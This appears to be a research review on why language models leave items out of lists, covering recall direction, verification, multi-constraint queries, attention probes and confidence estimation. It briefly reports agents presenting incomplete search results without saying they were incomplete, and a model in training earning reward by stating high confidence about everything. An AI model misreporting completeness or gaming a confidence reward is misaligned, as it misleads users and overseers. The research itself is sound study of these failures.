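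These figures probably exaggerate the difference between storage and recall, because passing either of two tests is much easier than passing all of the other four. Suppose a model had a 90 percent chance of passing each of the six tests, independently of the others. It would count as having encoded $1 - 0.1^2$, or 99 percent, of the facts, but as knowing only $0.9^4$, or 66 percent. This 33-point gap is about as large as the one Calderon and colleagues found, even though every test in this example is equally hard. The real distortion should be smaller, since results for the same fact are unlikely to be independent. The distortion would also widen the gap between well-known and obscure facts.

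The results with reasoning are more convincing. A model that reasons without documents or search receives no new information, so any fact it then recalls must have been in its weights or follow from facts that were. Among models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20 percent of those they had not encoded. Because each question was about a single simple fact, Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mostly helped the models recall the fact rather than deduce it.

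Some of the items missing from ListQA answers are therefore probably in the models' weights, but we can't tell how many. Calderon and colleagues did not test lists, and their facts come from running text, while ListQA's come from tables. Small models also lack many facts outright. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 had failed to encode 85 percent of the test facts, and the largest had failed to encode 23 percent.

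### From a property to all the items that have it

A model may be able to confirm a fact when asked about it alone but still leave it out of a list, because the two tasks require recall in different directions. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted Snapdragon Stadium, which opened in San Diego in 2022, when answering a ListQA question about large stadiums and arenas that opened in California between 2017 and 2024. A typical article about the stadium gives its name first, then its location and opening date. The question "When did Snapdragon Stadium open?" follows the same order. The list question instead gives the location and a range of dates, and the model has to produce the name.

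In mathematical terms, suppose the training text relates an item $a$ to a property $b$ by some relation $R$, such as "opened in". A list query asks for

$$R^{-1}(b) = \{a : a \, R \, b\}$$

that is, every item with that property. *Sula* has one year of first publication, but a great many novels share that year.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which only one item has the property. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), they trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on short statements about invented people. Some put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. Each group covered 30 facts, with 30 paraphrases of each.

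The models did well only when the question followed the order of the training statements. After training on descriptions followed by names, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for a description 96.7 percent of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1 percent of the time. After training on names followed by descriptions, it gave the right description 50 percent of the time. It never gave the right name for a description, and it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models and more paraphrases did not help.

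Berglund and colleagues suggest a possible cause. A model trained on "A is B" learns to predict B after A. The update may add information about B to the model's representation of A, but that training step doesn't reward adding information about A to its representation of B. The problem disappears when "A is B" is in the prompt, since the model can then read the statement in either direction. This may be another reason the source page helps so much in ListQA.

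In a test on real people, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. For instance, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence than the training experiment because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals, but Meta's Llama models, tested before any such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

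Later work found that the effect depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns partly by filling in blanks, reached about 80 percent accuracy on one of the reversed tasks, while Llama scored zero. A modified training method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversed questions. They argue that adding more ordinary text won't remove the problem, because most facts appear so rarely that many will appear in only one order.

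The effect is much smaller in recent models. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of encoded facts when the question ran in the direction of the source text and 74 percent when it ran in reverse. Reasoning narrowed this gap from 9 points to 2. When the models could choose from four options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. The models had evidently learned some connection in both directions, but used it less reliably when they had to produce the name themselves.

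An effect of 9 points can't explain most of the failure on ListQA. However, the model has to produce only one name at a time in these experiments, while a list query requires all of them. The direction of the text also can't fully explain the failure, because many web pages are lists. The Wikipedia tables behind ListQA were probably in the models' training data, and a table of stadiums in California gives the property first and then the items. But no table is likely to contain the exact selection that a question asks for, such as stadiums with more than 15,000 seats that opened after 2016.

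### Asking about listed items one at a time

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (September 2023), Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues tested Llama 65B on 56 list questions, such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" Only about 17 percent of the names it listed were correct. When they asked about each person separately, with questions such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", the model was right about 70 percent of the time.

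A model can get a list item wrong but answer a separate question about it correctly. For example, it might list Clinton as a politician born in New York, then correctly give her birthplace as Chicago. The two percentages can therefore be used to estimate how many of its own mistakes the model could have caught. Assuming one question per person, people who belonged on the list account for at most 17 of the 70 points. At least 53 points must come from people who did not belong, and they made up 83 percent of the list. So the model could have used its own answers to reject at least 64 percent of its wrong items ($53/83$).

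Dhuliawala and colleagues developed a procedure called chain-of-verification, in which the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them, and revises the draft. In the best versions, the model can't see its draft while answering the questions, which stops it from repeating its mistakes. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions, because models tend to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question suggests.

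On the birthplace lists, the procedure cut the average number of wrong names per answer from 2.95 to 0.68 and raised precision from 17 to 36 percent. It also cut the number of correct names from 0.59 to 0.38, so the model threw away about a third of its right answers. (On a harder set of lists, precision rose from 12 to 22 percent, but some of the published counts of right and wrong names don't match the published precision.)

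The experiment measures wrong items, not omissions. The questions asked for "some" people, and the reference lists had about 600 names each, so no one expected a complete answer. Checking a draft can remove names but can't easily add people the draft left out. The procedure did raise recall, from 38 to 46 percent, on a separate set of 418 questions with several short answers. These included questions like who invented the printing press and in what year, where correcting a wrong date supplies an answer the question explicitly asks for.

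A similar comparison for omissions would require asking the model about each item it left out. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* comes close to doing this. It found that 2026 models that write answer keys could recognize acceptable answers they had failed to list. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran did not ask their models about missing items one by one, so ListQA doesn't show how many of those items a model could have confirmed.

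### Short lists and padded lists

A model that can produce the right items still has to decide when to stop. ListQA makes that decision easier than usual because the prompt states that every answer has between 3 and 10 items. People asking for a list rarely know the number in advance, and without the stated range a model might stop sooner or continue longer.

Even with the hint, many responses listed fewer than three items. Without reasoning, this happened on 12 percent of questions for Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 percent for Gemma 4 31B. Reasoning almost eliminated these short lists for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models but increased them from 14 to 22 percent for GPT-5.4 mini.

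Training a model to follow instructions seems to make short lists more common. The version of Gemma 4 31B without this training gave fewer than three items on only 3.6 percent of questions, and two Qwen models showed the same pattern. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran suggest that the training makes models more conservative. But the versions without it saw five example answers first, which may have prompted them to write lists of a similar length. Their longer lists weren't better, and Gemma's F1 rose from 9.1 to 16.0 with the training.

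Short lists do not explain most of the missing items. People graded some of the responses by hand, which allows a comparison of length with accuracy.

| Model | Items per response | Precision | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.0 | 38.5 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.4 | 34.6 | 37.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 7.0 | 15.5 | 19.1 |

A list's precision and completeness are equal when it has as many items as the answer set. The two scores are nearly equal for Claude and GPT-5.4, so these models typically listed about the right number of items, but more than 60 percent of those items were wrong. A reader who knew how many items to expect could not have told from the length of the list that most of the correct ones were missing.

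Qwen's lists were longer and less accurate. When asked which Academy Awards the 2022 film *All Quiet on the Western Front* won, it gave the four correct ones and added Best Picture, Best Director and Best Sound. The film was nominated for two of those three, so some of the wrong answers nearly qualified.

### Asking for everything

In September and October 2026, Giordano and Razniewski ran their open-ended test on 20 models, asking each for everything it could recall about a subject. In the prompt, they asked for facts in the form of a subject, a relation and an object, and suggested 50 to 100 or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. They used a sample of 500 subjects for the main comparison.

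No model covered more than 34.9 percent of the reference facts, although precision went as high as 92.8 percent. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, with a precision of 64.0 percent, while GPT-5.4 had a recall of 26.4 percent and a precision of 84.4 percent. The low recall is partly due to the method, because "everything" about a subject has no definite limit and the reference facts are themselves unreliable. When Giordano and Razniewski ran the reference facts through their own precision check, only 56 percent of those from web pages passed, compared with 91 percent of those from Wikipedia.

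Changes in recall within one model are more informative because its weights stay the same. With its reasoning effort raised from low to high, Claude Opus 4.6 went from giving 11 facts per subject to giving 23. Its recall rose from 17.2 to 30.6 percent, while its precision fell from 85.3 to 76.9 percent. At low effort, it had therefore stopped well before running out of correct facts.

Claude's recall rose partly because it answered for more subjects. It returned an empty list for 90 of the 500 subjects at low effort and for 15 at high effort. But the share of subjects with any answer rose by less than a fifth, while recall rose by more than three quarters, so most of the gain came from longer answers. The model may have been able to reach some of the extra facts only by reasoning, as in the experiments on single facts. More effort made little difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

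How readily a model outputs facts can also change from one release to the next. In a smaller test on 200 subjects, F1 fell from 41.7 for GPT-5.1 to 23.4 for GPT-5.2, then rose to 44.3 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2 had the highest precision of the nine OpenAI models tested, at 87.7 percent, but a recall of only 13.5 percent. Its training more plausibly made it output fewer facts than erased nearly half of those stored in GPT-5.1. Similarly, GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, but for at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training is responsible, which may also have affected GPT-4's results on celebrities' parents.

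Asking for more facts helps only up to a point. As the number of facts suggested in the prompt increased, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 20.7 to 27.4 percent, but its precision fell from 77.7 percent to between 71 and 73 percent. Its F1 stopped improving before the suggested range reached the standard 50 to 100. DeepSeek V3.2's precision fell further, from 68.6 percent to between 49 and 55 percent.

Models also invented facts about subjects that don't exist. Giordano and Razniewski made up 100 subjects, such as the "Valdora Strait" and the "U-Bahn Dresden", and told the models to return an empty list for any subject they didn't know. GPT-5.4 gave facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. DeepSeek gave an average of 45 facts for each subject it described, close to the number the prompt suggests for a very popular subject, while GPT-5.4 gave about 10 and Llama about 7.

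## Checking several constraints at once

If a query asks for Toni Morrison's novels from 1970 to 1980 with one-word titles, the only answer is *Sula*. *Song of Solomon* was published in that period but its title is too long, and *Beloved* has a one-word title but was published later, so a model has to check both conditions together. It also has to choose the title before it starts writing, because a model that has already written "Song" will very likely complete the wrong title.

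### First letters, last letters and word counts

A model can satisfy some constraints with its first token and others only with its last. If a book title must start with "s", any token beginning with that letter will do, as long as a real title can follow. If the title must end with "a", the model has to select a title with that ending, such as *Sula*, before it writes the first letter. Abdin and colleagues give this as the reason GPT-4 did much better on first letters than on last letters in the book lists.

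Yuksekgonul and colleagues found the same gap in a simpler task. They asked three sizes of Meta's 2023 Llama 2 models for an English word with a given first letter and a given last letter. The prompt ended with "Yes, one such word is", so the model had to produce the word immediately. The smallest model got the first letter right 93 percent of the time and the last letter 23 percent, while the largest got them right 85 and 32 percent of the time. Some of this gap comes from the questions, which covered all 676 pairs of letters, including pairs that few or no English words fit. A model asked for a word that starts with "x" and ends with "j" can still get the "x" right.

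GPT-4 also made more mistakes with last letters when Abdin and colleagues gave it a single title to check, which left nothing to plan, so planning ahead can't be the whole explanation. The way models receive text probably contributes. A model's input is a series of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, not letters. *Sula* might arrive as one token or as "S" and "ula", and the model has to learn each token's spelling from its training text. Dictionaries, indexes and alphabetical lists link words to their first letters, but few texts sort words by their last. Neither group tested this explanation.

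Word-count constraints are difficult because the model has to determine a title's length before writing it, and tokens don't line up neatly with words. GPT-4 judged the word count of a single title correctly only 58 percent of the time, when guessing would give about 50 percent.

Models have trouble with counting even when a task needs no factual recall. In *BENCHAGENTS*, Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2024) tested seven models on scheduling meetings and writing long texts to detailed specifications. All seven did worse as the number of constraints grew, and their failures often involved constraints that required numerical or logical reasoning.

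### Negated constraints

Negated constraints looked easy in the book lists mainly because they rule out so few titles. A model that ignored "no city name in the title" and copied out the author's whole list would have had 92 percent precision and included every correct title. GPT-4 had 93 percent precision and missed 9 percent of the correct titles, so it gained almost nothing by trying to apply the constraint. It did better with "no person's name in the title", reaching 90 percent precision, compared with 77 percent for copying the whole list.

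A model can therefore score well even when a constraint has no effect on its answers. One way to check is to remove the constraint and see whether the answer changes. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on questions with an unstated prerequisite. The models tended to give the answer that the prerequisite called for even when it no longer applied.

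Negation is harder when the model has to check it against facts about the world. Zhong, Shi and colleagues (2022) used facts from Wikidata to build *RoMQA*, a benchmark of questions with many answers. In one question, the model must list Western classical pianists who were not born in Paris. Biographies rarely state where someone was not born, but the model can include David Fray because he was born in Tarbes and a person has only one birthplace.

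That shortcut fails for another of their questions, which asks for a linebacker who played for the Chicago Bears but not for the Carolina Panthers. A player can have many teams, so knowing one of them doesn't rule out another. To check even a single candidate, the model needs a complete list of the teams he played for.

### Attention as a sign of error

In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues examined Llama 2's internals for signs of whether it would satisfy a constraint. Each layer of the model contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the one the model is processing. A head assigns a weight to each token it can draw on, and the weights add up to 1. The larger a token's weight, the more its information counts.

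Yuksekgonul and colleagues recorded these attention weights at the last token before the answer, measuring each head's weight on the words that state the constraint. When a constraint had several tokens, they took the largest weight, because the most informative token varies. For the basketball player Kelly Oubre Jr., "Oubre" received the most attention and "Jr." very little.

When they asked for players' birth years, answers were more often right when attention to the player's name was stronger. They then built SAT Probe, which predicts from the weights alone whether an answer meets a constraint:

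$$P(\text{constraint } k \text{ met}) = \sigma(w \cdot A_k + b)$$

Here $A_k$ holds the attention weights on constraint $k$, one for each head in each layer, or 1,024 numbers for the smallest model and 5,120 for the largest. The function $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. The researchers fitted $w$ and $b$ to answers they had already marked right or wrong. For a question with two constraints, they multiplied the two probabilities.

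They tested the probe on ten datasets with more than 40,000 questions in total. Seven have one constraint:

- the birth years of basketball players
- the founding years of football teams
- the directors of movies
- the performers of songs
- people's mother tongues
- people's citizenships
- the locations of organizations' headquarters

The other three have two constraints and make up about a tenth of the questions. They ask for a book by a given author from a given period, a Nobel Prize winner born in a given city, and a word with given first and last letters.

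The table compares the probe with the model's confidence, meaning the probability the model assigned to its own answer. The scores are AUROCs, the chance that a predictor ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. All figures are for the largest model, Llama 2 70B.

| Question | Constraints | Confidence | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's birth year | 1 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
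| Movie's director | 1 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Person's citizenship | 1 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Person's mother tongue | 1 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Book by author and period | 2 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Nobel winner by birthplace | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Word by first and last letter | 2 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Neither predictor was better throughout, and a combination of the two usually did best. The probe's main advantage is that it gives a separate prediction for each constraint, which a single confidence figure can't do. On the book questions, it scored 0.85 for whether the author was right and 0.82 for whether the date was right. For the two smaller models, attention from the first half of the layers was usually enough for the prediction, so a system could abandon a likely error before finishing the computation.

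The probe partly detects fame. The attention weights also predicted how many sitelinks a basketball player had, and models are more accurate about famous people. But fame doesn't fully explain the probe's score, since a predictor based on sitelinks alone scored 0.74 on the birth-year questions, below the probe's 0.81.

The one-constraint questions also provide little evidence about checking. In "Tell me the year the basketball player Kobe Bryant was born in", the constraint is the player's name, so attention to it reflects looking up a fact more than testing a candidate against a condition. The two-constraint questions are closer to a list query, but they still ask for only one item. None of the ten datasets shows whether attention predicts omissions from a list.

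### Whether attention causes correct answers

Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggested that future work could try to fix errors by changing the model's attention to constraints. Researchers have since done something similar for instructions. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) introduced a way to increase attention to chosen parts of a prompt whenever the model's attention to them is too low. With this method, seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters followed instructions better. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a theory of why this works, in which instructions compete with the rest of the prompt and fail when the rest has more influence.

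These methods change attention directly, so they are good evidence that attention affects whether a model follows an instruction. That evidence doesn't extend to recall, because more attention to "1970 to 1980" can't supply a publication date that the model never learned.

More attention to the constraints can also accompany failure. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had solved and turned features of its own solution into constraints. If the model had used two equations, for instance, they might tell it to use two equations. These constraints should have been harmless, but models then failed some of the problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 85 percent of its successes on questions that require combining several facts. On math problems, attention to the constraints was higher in failed answers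 than in successful ones, and the gap widened toward the end of the answer.

Some of those failures are unrelated to constraints. When Qi and colleagues reworded math problems at greater length without adding constraints, six models failed 2 to 7 percent of the problems they had previously solved. With constraints, they failed 9 to 14 percent. Rewording alone could therefore explain about half of the loss in most of these models.

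The attention result is also compatible with the earlier one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured attention just before the answer, to words the model needed to find a fact. Qi and colleagues measured it throughout the answer, to side conditions about method, style or length. Too much attention to side conditions might disrupt the reasoning, but the model might also return to them because its solution has already gone wrong. *When Thinking Fails* (2025), which examines how reasoning affects instruction following, found a more intuitive pattern in which attention to the constraints often rose as the model wrote its answer when reasoning helped.

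*COMPASS* (2026) gives a more general reason for caution about probes. Attention heads whose activity predicts a correct answer may have no effect on the answer, or may even push it the wrong way. The *COMPASS* method instead selects heads by how they shift the answer's first token, and adjusting those heads made three open models more accurate on short math problems. SAT Probe selects only for prediction, so its success doesn't show that the heads it relies on help the model satisfy constraints. In these studies, the link between attention and success on factual questions with several constraints is still only a correlation.

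### The product rule for constraints

If a model satisfies each of $k$ constraints with probability $q$, and the outcomes are independent, then

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ satisfied}) = q^k$$

This is the same arithmetic that makes long lists hard to get entirely right, with constraints in place of items.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this rule with *COMPLEXIF*, a benchmark of instruction following. They gave 14 models 1,245 conversations with one to three constraints on the form of the final response, and a program checked each constraint. In one conversation, the model had to write a poem in which the last word of each sentence is the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 failed because it ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light".

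The models solved an average of 33.5 percent of tasks with one constraint, 21.7 percent of those with two, and 13.7 percent of those with three. But every model did better than the product rule predicts, by an average of 3.0 percentage points with two constraints and 6.0 with three. The table shows the calculation for three of the models, with $q$ taken from tasks with the same number of constraints. All figures are percentages.

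| Model | Constraints | Individual constraints satisfied ($q$) | Predicted, $q^k$ | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 63.9 | 40.8 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 60.5 | 22.1 | 31.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 46.9 | 22.0 | 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 42.3 | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 26.4 | 7.0 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 26.5 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to some tasks being hard in every respect, which concentrates failures in those tasks. Errors on lists cluster by subject in a similar way. When failures cluster, multiplying the probabilities of satisfying each constraint, as SAT Probe does, can underestimate how often a model satisfies all of them.

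Task selection probably matters too. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model could satisfy all its constraints in at least one of eight attempts. This removed tasks whose constraints conflict, and it probably left easier constraints in the tasks that have several. Models satisfied 33.4 percent of constraints that appeared alone, but 40.1 percent of those in pairs. If $q$ comes from the single-constraint tasks instead, the models did about 8 points better than the product rule predicts with either two or three constraints.

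In conversations of 4 to 10 user turns, models satisfied constraints from the first turn as often as those from just before the final response, so forgetting doesn't seem to be the problem. The kind of constraint mattered far more, with success rates ranging from about 20 percent for rules about sentences to 53 percent for rules about formatting. The hardest constraint was to write a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the models never managed it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 4 of 31 tasks.

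Reasoning before the answer raised the success rate of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3 to 37.6 percent. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model plan around the constraints and check them before responding. If so, it should help most with constraints that a model otherwise can't check until it has finished writing, such as the last letter of a title.

COMPLEXIF measures control over the form of a response, not factual recall. A model that breaks a formatting rule can fix the error by rewriting the sentence, but rewriting can't make *Tar Baby* a novel of the 1970s. Factual constraints may also be less independent of each other than formatting constraints. A model trained on a lot of text about a book is likely to get both its author and its date right, but it may get neither right for an obscure book.

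### More constraints or fewer answers

RoMQA tests factual constraints more directly, although its results are from 2022. Zhong and colleagues grouped related questions into clusters. One cluster asks for pianists born in Paris, for those who also play Western classical music, and for classical pianists not born there. A system that understands the constraints should cope with every version, so each cluster's score is its lowest F1:

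$$F_1^R(Q) = \min_i F_1(q_i)$$

In the easier form of the test, a system chooses from 100 candidates. The best system was a small language model that Zhong and colleagues had trained on such questions and supplied with retrieved text. It averaged an F1 of 63.8 out of 100 on individual questions but 37.9 on the worst question in each cluster. OPT-175B, a much larger Meta model given eight examples and no retrieved text, averaged 38.5 on individual questions. Accepting all 100 candidates scored 33.5.

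Zhong and colleagues conclude that the systems are not robust to changes in the constraints. The drop from 63.8 to 37.9 overstates this, because the lowest of several scores is almost always below their average. Even a method that ignores the constraints and accepts every candidate drops from 33.5 to 12.8. If $S$ of the 100 candidates are right, that method's F1 is $2S/(100+S)$, which is 0.67 for 50 right answers and about 0.10 for five. A large part of the systems' drop could therefore come from clusters that include a question with few right answers.

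When Zhong and colleagues trained the same small model with exactly the sentences that support each constraint, the drop was much smaller, from 95.0 to 83.4. Most of the best system's trouble with varied constraints seems to come from missing evidence. However, the test was made easier by leaving out facts that contradict a constraint. The model only had to check that every constraint had support, and never had to reject Fray as a Paris-born pianist because of a sentence giving his birthplace as Tarbes.

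F1 was lower on questions with more constraints and higher on questions with more answers. But questions with more constraints usually have fewer answers, so these results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from each. The book lists have the same problem, since adding a second constraint lowered precision but also left fewer titles to find.

Separating the two effects would require questions with different numbers of constraints but equally many answers. For example, Morrison published three novels between 1970 and 1980, and three with one-word titles between 1970 and 1995 (*Sula*, *Beloved* and *Jazz*). Both queries select three of her eleven novels, so their constrainedness is the same, but the second adds a condition on the title. A fair comparison would need many such pairs with constraints of similar difficulty, because a lower score on the second query might only mean that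 models are bad at counting words.

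## Confidence when several answers are right

A list would be more useful if it came with a reliable sign of which items to doubt. One common way to get such a sign is to ask a model the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and measure how often the responses agree. A model that knows which novel Toni Morrison published in 1973 should name *Sula* almost every time, while a model that is guessing should name different books. With $N$ responses, the confidence in an answer $a$ is

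$$\text{confidence}(a) = \frac{\text{number of responses that give } a}{N}$$

This works without access to a model's internals. It also does well on short questions with one answer, where *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) reports that accuracy rises with agreement.

### Right answers that disagree

The method assumes that disagreement among responses means doubt, which is wrong when a question has several right answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, illustrate this with two questions about painkillers. When asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model gives acetaminophen in 18 of 20 responses, for a confidence of 0.9. When asked for an over-the-counter drug for a headache, it is again right 18 times, but 6 responses name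 acetaminophen and 12 name ibuprofen. Confidence in acetaminophen falls to 0.3, its share of the 20 responses, and even ibuprofen would get only 0.6.

To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues built MACE, a set of 12,000 questions with 1, 2, 4 or 6 correct answers. A typical question asks for one person who received a certain award between two years, and widening the range of years adds correct answers without changing the wording. They tested 15 ways of estimating confidence on models ranging from 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B as percentages.

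| Correct answers per question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Confidence from agreement | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Confidence the model states | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

Accuracy rose because more answers were correct, but agreement among the model's answers fell by 15.4 points. Its stated confidence hardly changed and was far too high throughout. For Llama 3.1 8B, agreement fell by only 5.6 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to larger models knowing more of the correct answers and so alternating between them more.

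Their remedy is to add up the model's confidence in all its likely answers. They group responses that mean the same thing into clusters $C_1, \dots, C_M$, and write $P(C_m)$ for the total probability that the model assigned to the responses in cluster $m$. The confidence for the question is

$$\text{confidence} = \sum_{m:\; P(C_m) > \tau} P(C_m)$$

where $\tau$ is a cutoff that removes unlikely answers. The probabilities have to come from the model itself. Each cluster's share of the responses would not work without a cutoff, because the shares always add up to 1 and every question would get the same score. The model's own probabilities give a high total when it favors a few answers and a low one when it scatters over many.

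The sum does only slightly better than plain agreement. On single-answer questions, Llama 3.1 70B's AUROC (the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one) was 0.805 with the sum and 0.802 with agreement. On a mixture of all four question types, it was 0.767 with the sum and 0.753 with agreement. Setting $\tau$ to zero worked about as well as tuning it, so a user could skip the clustering. AUROC measures only ranking, so these results don't show that answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80 percent of the time.

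MACE prompts models for one valid answer rather than the full list. Its summed score also applies to the whole question, not to each answer. If a model favors acetaminophen, ibuprofen and one wrong drug, the total will be high, but it won't show which of the three to reject.

### Agreement between whole lists

When a question asks for every answer, a model that knows both headache drugs can name both in each response instead of choosing between them. Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) tested this in *MAQA* with 2,042 questions that have several answers, such as who judged the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. They took five responses to each question and measured how similar the responses were.

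Agreement predicted the precision of these lists about as well as it predicted accuracy on single-answer questions. Averaged over five models, the AUROC was 0.781 for lists and 0.787 for single answers. On world-knowledge questions alone, it was 0.788 for lists and 0.810 for single answers. The two sets of questions come from different sources, so the comparison is loose, but agreement did not show the collapse on lists that MACE might suggest. The AUROC fell more for methods based on next-token probability. The best of these, tested on a partly different group of models, fell from 0.664 on single answers to 0.612 on lists.

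Agreement between lists is weak evidence that nothing is missing, however. If a model answers the query about Morrison's novels of 1970 to 1980 with *Sula* and *Song of Solomon* five times out of five, agreement and precision are both perfect, but every list omits *The Bluest Eye*. A list therefore needs a confidence for each item and another for the claim that the list is complete.

### Confidence in each item

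One could score each title by generating the list several times and counting how many of the lists include it. Another approach is to train a model to state its confidence in every claim. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to split its answer into claims, give each a confidence between 0 and 1, and drop those below a threshold.

The share of correct claims rose from 45.7 to 65.9 percent on biographies and from 74.5 to 90.2 percent on LongFact, another test of long answers. Recall stayed competitive with the original model's. The confidence scores improved less. On FactBench, a test built from real user requests, their AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667, so the model still gave a wrong claim a higher score than a right one about a third of the time. On biographies, AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.676. The training evidently made the model more accurate without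 making it much better at detecting its remaining errors.

Liu and Wang trained confidence and accuracy in separate stages because training them together failed. As the model's claims became more accurate, it could get most of the reward by being confident about everything, and about 95 percent of its confidence scores ended up above 0.9.

*LoVeC* (2025) trains a model to attach a confidence to each sentence. The training penalizes confidence that doesn't match the sentence's accuracy, but not a false sentence as such. This would suit a list with one item per sentence, because a reader could see which items have low confidence and decide whether to check them.

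### Confidence that nothing is missing

Models often present incomplete search results without a warning. In the document-search test by Zhang and colleagues, agents running two OpenAI models found on average 63 and 70 percent of the relevant documents. In 184 of their 200 runs, the final message did not mention that the search was not exhaustive. Claude Opus 5.5, which missed fewer documents, included a warning that its results might be incomplete in 72 of 100 runs. A warning was warranted for the OpenAI agents, since the text they processed amounted to only 6 to 8 percent of the collection.

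In *SeekerGym*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models how complete their findings were. They gave the models some of the passages from a Wikipedia article or a machine learning survey paper and asked what share of the full document those passages made up. Four of the six did worse than someone who always guessed the average. All six overestimated the share when they had almost none of the passages.

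Kim and colleagues then used conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a margin of error. They compared a model's estimates of completeness with the true values on some documents and found the margin $\hat q$ that covers at least 90 percent of the errors. For a new document with an estimate $\hat c$, the true completeness should lie between $\hat c - \hat q$ and $\hat c + \hat q$ about 90 percent of the time, provided the document resembles the earlier ones.

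The method reached its 90 percent target for every model, but the margins were very wide. On Wikipedia, the margin was 38 percentage points for the best model, GPT-oss-120b, and 74 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Even if GPT-oss-120b estimated that it had everything, the lower limit would be only 62 percent. These are small or older models, and knowing how much of an article is missing is a different task from knowing whether an author wrote another book. Still, a margin this wide could never support the claim that a list is complete.

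Researchers also use conformal prediction to build sets of answers. The guarantee in *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) is that the set probably contains at least one acceptable answer, not all of them, so a set containing only ibuprofen would satisfy it for the headache question. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) points out that a set built from a model's responses also can't include an answer that none of them gave.

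Repeated lists do contain some evidence about what they leave out. If many titles have appeared only once, the next request will probably bring new ones, while if every title has appeared many times, the model has probably run out. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies a formula that the statistician Anne Chao developed for this kind of problem, which ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If $f_1$ items have appeared once and $f_2$ have appeared twice, then

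$$\text{unseen items} \approx \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Suppose repeated requests for an author's books produce 12 different titles, of which four appear once and two appear twice. The formula gives an estimate of $4^2/(2 \times 2) = 4$ more titles. Its estimates tend to be low, so 4 is closer to a minimum.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a related estimator on lists of mathematical theorems and human diseases. They asked models for 20 theorems or 50 diseases at a time, over thousands of requests, then removed invalid names and merged duplicates. Llama 3 70B named 1,777 diseases, and they estimated that it could name 7,564. They write that models typically express 20 to 50 percent of what they know, but more than half of their estimates for theorems and diseases are above 50 percent.

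Checking the names first is essential because an invented title may well appear only once, and the formula would then count it as evidence of further real titles. A reader without a catalog can't easily remove invented titles.

A more basic limit is that the estimate covers only the answers the model can produce, which may be a small part of the full set. Qwen2.5 7B named 763 diseases, and the estimator predicted that further requests would add none. The database Li and colleagues used for checking lists 11,872, so the model had apparently run out of answers after covering only about 6 percent of the set.

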